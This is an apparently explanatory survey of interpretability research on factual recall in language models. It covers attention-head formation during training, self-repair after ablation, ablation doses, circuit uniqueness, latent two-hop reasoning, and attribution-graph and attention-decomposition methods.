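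The model first reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 104 billion tokens of training text, and on names of people after about 293 billion. Meanwhile, the number of heads that regularly appeared on the routes rose from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of all heads. Most of the early heads contributed to all kinds of tokens in the sentence. The number of heads active only for the answers of a particular relation rose from 8 to 78, and the number active only for the answers to individual facts rose from 11 to 99.

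The heads for individual facts changed most. Hakimi and colleagues compared the set in each snapshot with the set in the final model, dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either. The result was only about 0.2 even for the last snapshot before the final model, though that snapshot came after 838 billion of the 2.7 trillion training tokens, with more than two-thirds of training still to go. A head could also qualify by appearing on the route for a single answer token, so small changes around the threshold may explain some of the turnover.

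The MLP layers kept their roles more consistently than the heads did, but the comparison is uneven. Hakimi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for MLP layers and 0.1 for heads, and they treated each MLP layer as one unit even though it contains thousands of neurons. They acknowledge that both choices could make the MLP layers look more general and stable than they are.

The study did not test its routes by intervention, because activation patching across 40 snapshots of a model this size would have taken too much compute. Its results show which heads contributed substantially to the model's internal vectors at each stage of training, but not whether the answers depended on those heads.

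## Compensation after ablation and other limits on what interventions show

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a component by ablating it, which means deleting its output or replacing it with something less informative, and checking whether the answer gets worse. But other components can partly restore the answer, an effect called self-repair, so a small decline doesn't necessarily mean that the ablated component had a small role.

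### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in GPT-2 small in 2022. In the names task, three name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, but removing all three reduced the score difference between the two names by only 5%. Using path patching on the model without those heads, the researchers then found other heads that affected the output directly. They called the eight strongest backup name-mover heads. Four of them closely resemble the originals, while the others behave differently, for example by copying both names equally.

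Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain every case.

They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at the last position with its output from other prompts, and compared two quantities:

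direct effect = what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer

total effect = how much that score falls after the ablation, with later layers free to respond

In "The Hydra Effect", the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. It should be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input. In the paper's examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after an earlier attention layer was ablated. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when attention promoted it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

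At that rate, a layer that adds 1.0 to the score of "Apple" would seem to add only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an effect of this size is usually still visible, so self-repair more often distorts the apparent size of a component's role than hides the role completely.

### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

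self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head raised the correct answer's score.

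Some self-repair happens without another component taking over the removed one's role. Suppose a head adds x to a score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x.

Normalisation can have a similar effect. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually shrinks this vector, so the division makes the remaining support for the answer larger than it was before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but consider the figure only a rough guide.

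### Ablations as doses

There are three common ways to ablate a component. Zero ablation sets its output to zero, mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output. Mean ablation removes what varies across the prompts, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name.

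Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. The dose given to a core neuron is

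dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the researcher gives the neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal values on the two paired statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value from the other statement.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The doses on the true statement would then be as follows.

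| Ablation | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Resample from a true statement with the same value | 3 | 1 |
| Mean over equal numbers of true and false statements | 2 | 0 |
| Resample from the false partner | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation here goes well beyond removing the signal for "true". On the false statement, it amounts to a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. Two studies that both report removing a component may therefore have changed it in quite different ways.

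Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components contributed to the correct verdict at different doses, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The term "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons and parts of attention heads, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they work against the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

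For example, a counterweight with an own term of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5 lowers the correct answer's score by 1.0 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 at a dose of zero. A researcher who compares only these two states would think that the component had become active to compensate for the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the counterweight was active all along, and that ablation only removes what it was counteracting.

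The straight line is good evidence of a gradual response, but only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response levels off, and zero ablation can produce doses in that range. These results come from one task and from 81 directions chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. In a further test on the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line, all as counterweights. The other three did not, so other mechanisms may be involved.

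### Removing the main circuit first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use self-repair to find the components responsible for it. They remove a known set of components, called the primary set, and score every other component u by

growth(u) = effect of ablating u without the primary set − effect of ablating u in the intact model

The effect is the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution. A component that matters equally in both states scores zero, even if it is important.

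Gong and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by how much each head's effect changed. A randomly chosen backup head from the 2022 list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 76% when heads were ranked only by their effect after the removal, and 67% for the best comparison method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the first ranking method's figure fell to about 40%, below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

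Removing the name movers lowered the score difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this response kept the score difference from falling further, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. The score difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead, though the random result varied widely. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it measures the effect of blocking the response.

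The method is less convincing outside this circuit. Its ranking agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it chose completed a circuit for repeating earlier text better than random heads did, but they beat the models' next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison, in only five of the eight.

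### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Both 2026 studies found that compensation increases with the amount of damage, and neither could explain most of it by normalisation. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation fixed, the known backups still grew about 80% as much. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but Ahmad and colleagues swapped neuron values, which doesn't necessarily shrink the final vector as deleting a head tends to.

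Gong and colleagues disagree with Ahmad and colleagues about what the compensating components were doing before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant backups that the ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues hold that the ablation activates nothing, because the slope is the same before and after it. In Gong's figures, the backups together already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so they were not entirely dormant. Their rise to 1.68 is consistent with a fixed slope, but two points can't test this because a line fits any two points.

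Intermediate doses can distinguish the two accounts, because a component that switches on should stay flat at first and then rise as the dose increases. Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, which changes the number of missing heads but not the dose to each. Ahmad and colleagues did vary the dose, so the evidence favours their account for the seven heads that followed the line. Neither study asked the model to complete a fact, so the evidence doesn't settle the question for factual recall.

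Rushing and Nanda observed that some backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that these heads start to do so in the names task when they receive the input that the name movers normally receive. This suggests that backup heads may respond to the ablation because it leaves in place a signal that a name still needs copying, which the name movers would otherwise have cancelled.

### Whether a circuit is unique

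Compensation is one reason several sets of components may be able to produce the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested this by intervening on all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected MLP neurons at the last position.

In one experiment where Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions. But resampling their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depends on the neurons' usual output, but they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. Resampling can reveal this difference when a comparison with random neurons can't.

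The study's second experiment used chained questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. It copied in the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character. The model's preference then switched from the correct answer to the answer to the simpler question (in this example, from "Scar" to "Simba") in 10 of 11 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying random neurons' values never caused a switch.

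Between one and eight neurons were enough to switch the answer, depending on the chain and the model. In 3 of 10 chains for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, two sets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. This was more common when the model's original answer had a small lead, though the study chose its cut-off for "small" after seeing some of the data. A set of neurons that changes an answer is therefore often one of several that could change it.

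The groups transferred well to rephrasings of the same chain, where the ranking of the subsets was nearly identical. On other chains they moved the lead by only 9% to 18%, compared with more than 150% on their own chains. Copying values from a different chain also reduced the lead considerably, so part of the original effect came from general disruption rather than from copying in "Simba". The exact shares are uncertain because the models are small and the study covers at most 11 chains per model.

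### What positive and null results support

A test of necessity can miss a component that has a substitute. If either of two heads can supply "Apple", disrupting one head does not change the answer, but restoring either head in a disrupted run recovers it. A test of sufficiency can miss a component that works only together with another, as in the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first case to an OR gate and the second to an AND gate.

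Replacing a component's output with one from a different prompt can also give a different result from deleting it. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in", while after "The Louvre is in" each adds 3 to the lead of "Paris". Replacing one head's output with its Louvre version changes Rome's lead from 3 to −1, so the answer switches to "Paris". Deleting the head leaves "Rome" ahead by 2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in general, neither effect bounds the other, because replacement depends on how the component's value differs between the two prompts, while deletion depends on its value in the current one.

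| Intervention | What a clear effect supports | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block a connection or delete an output | The intact model needs it for its usual performance on these prompts | Another route or component may have made up for the loss |
| Replace an output with one from another prompt | The difference between the two outputs can change the answer | The component may carry something that both prompts share |
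| Restore an output in a disrupted run | The output is enough to recover the answer, given what else is still working | The component may be necessary but need others alongside it |

Every entry in the table assumes that the altered model still works roughly as usual. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions produce internal vectors unlike those that occur on real text. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes harmless changes, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed through the usual pathway, so a successful replacement can be as misleading as a failed one.

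A reliable effect also has a limited scope. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports a claim about how that edit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts. It doesn't establish that the circuit is the only one responsible for that behaviour.

### A null and a positive result on factual recall

In knockout experiments on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking GPT-2 XL's last position from attending to the relation in a single layer made no significant difference. This shows that the model can do without that connection when everything else is intact, but the model may still use the relation in that layer when nothing is blocked.

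Later components, like the neighbouring layers, may have made up for the loss. To check for this, a researcher could repeat the block while holding the later attention and MLP outputs at their values from the intact run. If the score of "Apple" then fell further than it did with the block alone, later components had been compensating. If it didn't, they might still have been compensating, because the blocked attention might normally affect the score through the components that the test holds fixed.

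Blocking attention to the subject across the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 40%, even when the model could still attend to the first token. The model therefore depends on this connection to give the answer its usual probability.

The drop doesn't show that the connection is sufficient. The extraction counts are a better test. In GPT-2 XL, they recovered only partly when the last position could attend to just itself and the final subject token, so attention to these two positions is enough to extract the answer on many prompts, but not all.

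## Two-hop questions: evidence for a step-by-step route

A model that takes the step-by-step route to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" first finds the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then uses it to reach Yoko Ono. To establish this route, researchers have to show that the bridge entity is present and that the answer depends on it. The studies below, nearly all on models released by 2024, give better evidence that the bridge entity is present than that the model uses it.

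### Testing each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The prompts cover 52 combinations of relations, such as the mother of a song's singer. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

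For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and computed

R(x) = log of the probability that the lens gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

Here x is the vector at that position in a given layer. They compared this recall score with the score from a prompt that doesn't refer to Stevie Wonder, made by changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the description had no effect on recall, the original prompt would score higher about half the time.

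When Yang and colleagues changed the song, the original prompt scored higher than the changed one in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, each in its best layer. When they changed the relation, the figures were 63% and 76%. They consider this substantial evidence for the first hop, and the evidence is stronger in larger models.

The 71% is less useful than it looks because it comes from the last of the model's 32 layers, so no later layer can use that vector for a second hop. At that depth, the score only measures how likely the model is to write "Stevie" next. The 63% comes from layer 20, where later layers could still use the result.

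For the second hop, Yang and colleagues asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder would bring the model's answer closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity of the two output distributions, p and q, with a consistency score:

C = −½ [H(p, q) + H(q, p)]

H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the distributions agree, so a higher C means more similar answers. They then moved x slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and checked whether C rose too. At the starting point, the rate of change is

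dC/dα = ∇C · ∇R

where α is the size of the step. The test therefore checks whether the change that strengthens recall and the change that improves consistency point in broadly the same direction. In the best layer, they did so in 64% of prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model, 65% for the 13-billion one and 61% for the 70-billion one. A randomly initialised model scored 50%.

Yang and colleagues call this evidence moderate. The rates are not far above chance and don't improve with model size. The test counts only the direction of the effect, so a negligible improvement counts as much as a large one. It shows that stronger recall would help, but doesn't establish that the model's original answer relied on recall. The test could also miss real reasoning, because it changes a single vector and tracks only the first token of the name, so Yang and colleagues suggest their results may be a lower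 bound.

For the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of prompts when the song changed and up to 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. If success on one hop were independent of success on the other, multiplying their separate rates would give about 45% (0.71 × 0.64) and 40% (0.63 × 0.64). The joint figures therefore seem to add little to the evidence for each hop, though the comparison is rough because the peak rates come from different layers.

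Results vary widely between relations, which the averages don't show. Questions about the president of the country with a given anthem passed the first test in at least 87% of cases and the second in at least 82%, in all three models. For up to 12 of the 52 combinations, the joint rate exceeded 64%. Yang and colleagues chose this threshold because it is 80% squared, so the "more than 80%" in their abstract is best read as a rate per hop.

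### Decoding the bridge entity and the answer

Biran and colleagues looked for the point in the network where each hop's result first appears. They took 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested two Llama 2 models, two Llama 3 models and two Pythia models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they dropped the questions it could answer without the source entity or without the first relation, which left 70,000 to 75,000 questions.

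They drew two samples per model from these questions. One contains 172 to 656 questions that the model answered correctly and whose first hop it also answered correctly when asked separately. The other contains 202 to 595 questions that the model got wrong even though it answered both single hops correctly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) argues for stricter test sets to exclude shortcuts more reliably.

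Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to decode vectors at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and at the last position ("is"). For correctly answered questions, the table gives the share in which they found each entity and, in brackets, the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, end of first hop | Bridge entity, last position | Final answer, last position |
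|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the first hop before the final answer appeared at the last position. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the first hop and later layers resolve the second.

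The criterion for finding an entity was generous. Each vector was inserted into every layer of the second prompt, three continuations were sampled each time, and one match was enough. For a 32-layer model, that is about 3,000 continuations per question, so some matches may be accidental. Running the same search for unrelated names would show how many.

Finding John Lennon in the vector at the end of the subject may not show that the model has taken the first hop. That vector contains many of the subject's attributes, and Lennon is an attribute of "Imagine", so Patchscopes might find him there even if the question were about the song's release date. Yang and colleagues' comparison that changes the relation addresses this problem because it keeps the song the same. Its result, 63% to 76%, is weaker, but it is the better guide to whether the model is responding to "the performer of".

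At the last position, the bridge entity first appeared later, on average, than the final answer in Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models. We would expect the opposite order if the last position used its own copy of the bridge entity to find the answer. Each average includes only successful decodings, so the averages cover different questions and don't prove that the order was reversed in any single case. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the layers follow the order of the hops.

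On the failed questions, Biran and colleagues still found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases. Many failures therefore probably arise after the first hop. They also found the correct final answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of the failures, although the model gave a different one. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in later layers in failures than in successes. The largest delay was three layers, in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

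The last step also looks different from the recall of a single fact. On correctly answered questions, an MLP update at the last position had the model's predicted token as its top token in 18% to 69% of cases, compared with 10% to 29% for attention updates. For single facts in GPT-2 XL, Geva's group found that attention updates did this far more often than MLP updates. The difference would fit a second lookup at the last position, but it is only suggestive because the models differ.

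### The transfer to the last position

Biran and colleagues tested whether information moves from "Imagine" to the last position by blocking attention between the two positions in windows of seven layers. The positions are adjacent in this prompt, so no token in between can relay the information, but it can still cross in layers outside the window.

On correctly answered questions, they counted the transfer as detected if the block made the model lose the correct answer, if Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the last position, or if the bridge entity was the top token in an attention or MLP update there. They detected the transfer by at least one of these criteria in 78% to 97% of these questions, depending on the model.

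Questions the models answered incorrectly scored about as high, at 71% to 95%, and higher than correctly answered ones in three of the six models. But the criterion for them was looser. They had no correct answer to disrupt, so any change in the generated text counted. The similar rates therefore don't show that the transfer works equally well in both groups, and the pooled rate can't explain why the models fail on some questions.

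The looser criterion also makes a finding about timing harder to interpret. In five of the six models, Biran and colleagues first detected the transfer in earlier layers for failed questions than for correct ones. They suggest that the information may move before the model has fully resolved the first hop. That may be right, but a test that accepts any change in the text would tend to give a positive result earlier anyway.

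A bigger difficulty is that the knockout can't distinguish between the two routes. A model that stored a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono would also need information about the song at the last position, so blocking attention to "Imagine" would damage its answer too. Decoding the bridge entity at the last position favours the step-by-step route, but doesn't show that the model uses the entity to answer. Patchscopes alone decoded the bridge entity there in 34% to 75% of correct cases, well below the combined rate in every model.

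### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures happen because the second hop starts too late. Suppose only the layers around layer 8 can link John Lennon to Yoko Ono, but information about Lennon reaches the last position at layer 16. The model has stored both facts but can't apply the second one, because each layer runs only once.

To test this with back-patching, the researcher runs the prompt, records the vector at one position in a later layer, and runs the same prompt again with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between then process it a second time.

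Depending on the model, this produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions when applied at the end of the first hop, and for 36% to 62% when applied at the last position. The last position gave the better result in all four Llama models, which suggests that their failures arise more often there.

The method's main strength is that the inserted vector comes from the same prompt. Nobody supplies the name John Lennon or Yoko Ono from outside, so the model must already have had what it needed to produce the answer.

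The success rates are harder to interpret, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A model with L layers has

N = L(L − 1)/2

pairs of a later and an earlier layer, which is 496 pairs for 32 layers and 3,160 for 80. Suppose each insertion had a small chance p of producing the correct answer by accident. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

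1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand and there are 496 pairs, the chance of at least one accidental success is 39%. The two 32-layer Llama models had success rates of 39% to 47%. The attempts aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors, and this makes at least one accidental success less likely for the same p. But p could be much higher for questions where the correct answer was already a close second.

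The layers where back-patching worked are better evidence than the number of times it worked. At the last position of Llama 2 13B, it worked most often when it moved a vector from an upper layer to a lower one, as the hypothesis predicts. At the end of the first hop, insertions into high layers never worked. This also fits the hypothesis, but it would happen even if the hypothesis were false, because by those layers the information has already moved to the last position.

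Back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers, but again this means only that at least one pair of layers preserved each answer. A stronger test would choose a single pair using some of the questions and apply it to the rest. Inserting unrelated vectors across the same pairs would show how often disturbing the model is enough to correct a wrong answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

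Even a convincing result would mainly show that more depth helps, and extra layers could help direct retrieval too. *Back Attention* (2025) turns the idea into a trained component. After an ordinary pass, a lower layer computes new queries and attends to vectors from higher layers. When trained from scratch, a one-layer transformer with this component learned faster than an ordinary one-layer transformer, and so did a two-layer transformer. Access to higher-layer vectors can make up for some missing depth, at least in a very small model.

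### Replacing the bridge entity or the relation

If the model uses the bridge entity, replacing it should change the answer in a predictable way. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For a prompt about the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, they replaced the representation of France at the last position with that of China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". In a second test, they replaced "official currency" with "capital", which should produce "Paris".

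Replacing the entity worked in 85% of cases for Llama and 97% for Qwen. Replacing the relation worked in 56% of cases for Llama and 55% for Qwen. The later layers can evidently take a country and a relation as separate inputs and combine them, because a single stored link between the Eiffel Tower and the euro would not explain the answer "Renminbi".

These results show what the model can do with an inserted entity, which may differ from what it normally does. They also seem to conflict with the Gemma-3-4B-it study by Zahedi's group, in which editing the state usually worked at the position of "Dallas" but rarely at the last position. The models, questions and interventions all differ, so it remains unclear whether the second hop usually happens at the last position.

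Yao and colleagues also divided the questions by how the model failed. In all the failures, the model had answered each single hop correctly. In "inconsistent" cases, it could answer at least one other two-hop question with the same bridge entity and second relation. In "incorrect" cases, it failed every such question. The table shows how often Patchscopes found each entity.

| Model and group | Bridge entity, end of first hop | Bridge entity, last position | Final answer, last position |
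|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correct | 63% | 68% | 57% |
| Llama, inconsistent | 75% | 60% | 23% |
| Llama, incorrect | 49% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen, correct | 71% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen, inconsistent | 74% | 64% | 39% |
| Qwen, incorrect | 47% | 19% | 25% |

In the inconsistent cases, the bridge entity reached the last position about as often as in the correct cases, but the final answer appeared much less often. In the incorrect cases, the bridge entity rarely reached the last position. Yao and colleagues propose that the signal is too weak in the inconsistent cases and that the transfer fails in the incorrect ones.

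To test this, they used back-patching and copied the vector at the end of the first hop directly to the last position. Back-patching worked better for the inconsistent cases, and direct copying usually worked better for the incorrect ones. This difference is more informative than a single success rate because a general tendency for disturbances to fix answers wouldn't explain it.

In some other failures, the model reaches the right answer but then loses it to a competing association. When asked for the country of citizenship of the creator of *Hamlet*, one model favoured "England" around layer 27 but finally answered "Denmark", where the play is set.

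### Where an edited fact takes effect

Knowledge editing provides a less direct test. If early layers carry out the first hop and later layers the second, editing a fact in an early layer should work better when the question uses that fact in the first hop, and editing it in a late layer should work better when the question uses it in the second.

Yao and colleagues compared success rates on multi-hop questions for ROME, which they applied to the fifth layer, and WISE, which changes later layers.

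| Editing method | Model | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | Llama | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| ROME (early layer) | Qwen | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| WISE (late layers) | Llama | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| WISE (late layers) | Qwen | 8.3% | 33.6% |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction, although the difference for ROME in Qwen is only about two percentage points. Hase's group found that successful edits are a poor guide to where a model stores a fact, so a single success rate would be weak evidence of location. The reversal between early and late edits is harder to explain unless the two hops happen at somewhat different depths.

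Yao and colleagues also used editing to examine shortcuts. They took questions that the model could answer without the first relation, which Biran's filters would discard, and edited the first fact. If a model only associated the Eiffel Tower with Paris, editing the tower's country shouldn't change its answer to "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is?" In Llama, about 65% of the answers changed to match the edit.

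This suggests that the filters discard some questions the model answers step by step. But an edit can create a route the model didn't use before. The same editing method, AlphaEdit, produced the right answer for only about 10% of multi-hop questions in one standard benchmark, so the 65% may depend heavily on which questions Yao and colleagues selected.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers the two-hop prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The paper uses attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed on an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*.

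Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The method therefore replaces the MLP neurons with learned features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and error terms make up the difference between it and the original. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove weak contributions. They then group related features by hand.

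In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote capital cities in general. Both the "Texas" features and the general capital-city features then promote "Austin". But the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate in parallel, both supporting the same answer.

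The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

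They then inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the step-by-step route, because the model applied "capital" to a state that the prompt didn't imply. Replacements that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the later steps are partly specialised for states.

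The swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the direct path. To inhibit features, Lindsey and colleagues set them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes beyond removing their contribution. A strong enough change on one route can outweigh the other, regardless of how much each normally contributes. The intervention method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important test.

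*ADAG* (2026), which describes groups of features automatically, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When the researchers steered a group labelled "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93%, so it stopped at the bridge entity. Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 53% but raised "Oklahoma" to 22% and "Atlanta" to 12%. Many other groups in the graph, labelled with other states and their capitals, had little effect on the output.

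Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas graph therefore shows that this model can use the step-by-step route, but not how often it does.

### Decomposing the attention pattern

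Lindsey and colleagues built the Dallas graph using attention patterns copied from the original model and held fixed. The graph can show that a feature at one position affects a feature at a later one, but not why a head attended to the earlier position or which heads carried the information. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which works with graphs of the same question in Gemma-2-2B, also holds attention fixed.

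Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method in July 2025 that fills part of this gap. Before the softmax, and leaving out the scaling, a head's score for position r attending to position c is

score(r, c) = x(r)ᵀ W x(c)

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is approximately a sum of features, with feature i at r having direction f(i) and activity a(i), and feature j at c having direction g(j) and activity b(j), the score becomes

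score(r, c) ≈ sum over i and j of a(i) b(j) f(i)ᵀ W g(j)

plus terms for biases and errors. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. As an invented example, suppose a feature for "a name should come next" has an activity of 2 at r, and a feature for "name of an aunt" has an activity of 3 at c. If the head's matrix gives this pair a strength of 1.5, the pair adds 9 to the score.

A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph:

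contribution of head h = a(s) a(t) [v(t)ᵀ O V v(s)] × A(t, s)

Here s and t are the source and target features, with activities a(s) and a(t) and directions v(s) and v(t). V and O are the head's value and output matrices, and A(t, s) is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by defining features in the residual stream at every layer and connecting only neighbouring layers. With this approach, the effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

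In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to repeat the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". The earlier graph showed only that the model had copied "Sally" from its first occurrence. The new method showed that the heads responsible attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for such names from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

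When they also held the other heads' attention patterns constant, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that without this step, some later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, which would be another case of self-repair.

The method explains attention scores but not how positions compete through the softmax. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because other positions have low scores, and researchers still have to find such effects by hand. Error terms can also hide information that moves between positions. The published examples cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and checks of simple statements, but not why the model attends to "Dallas" in the capital question.

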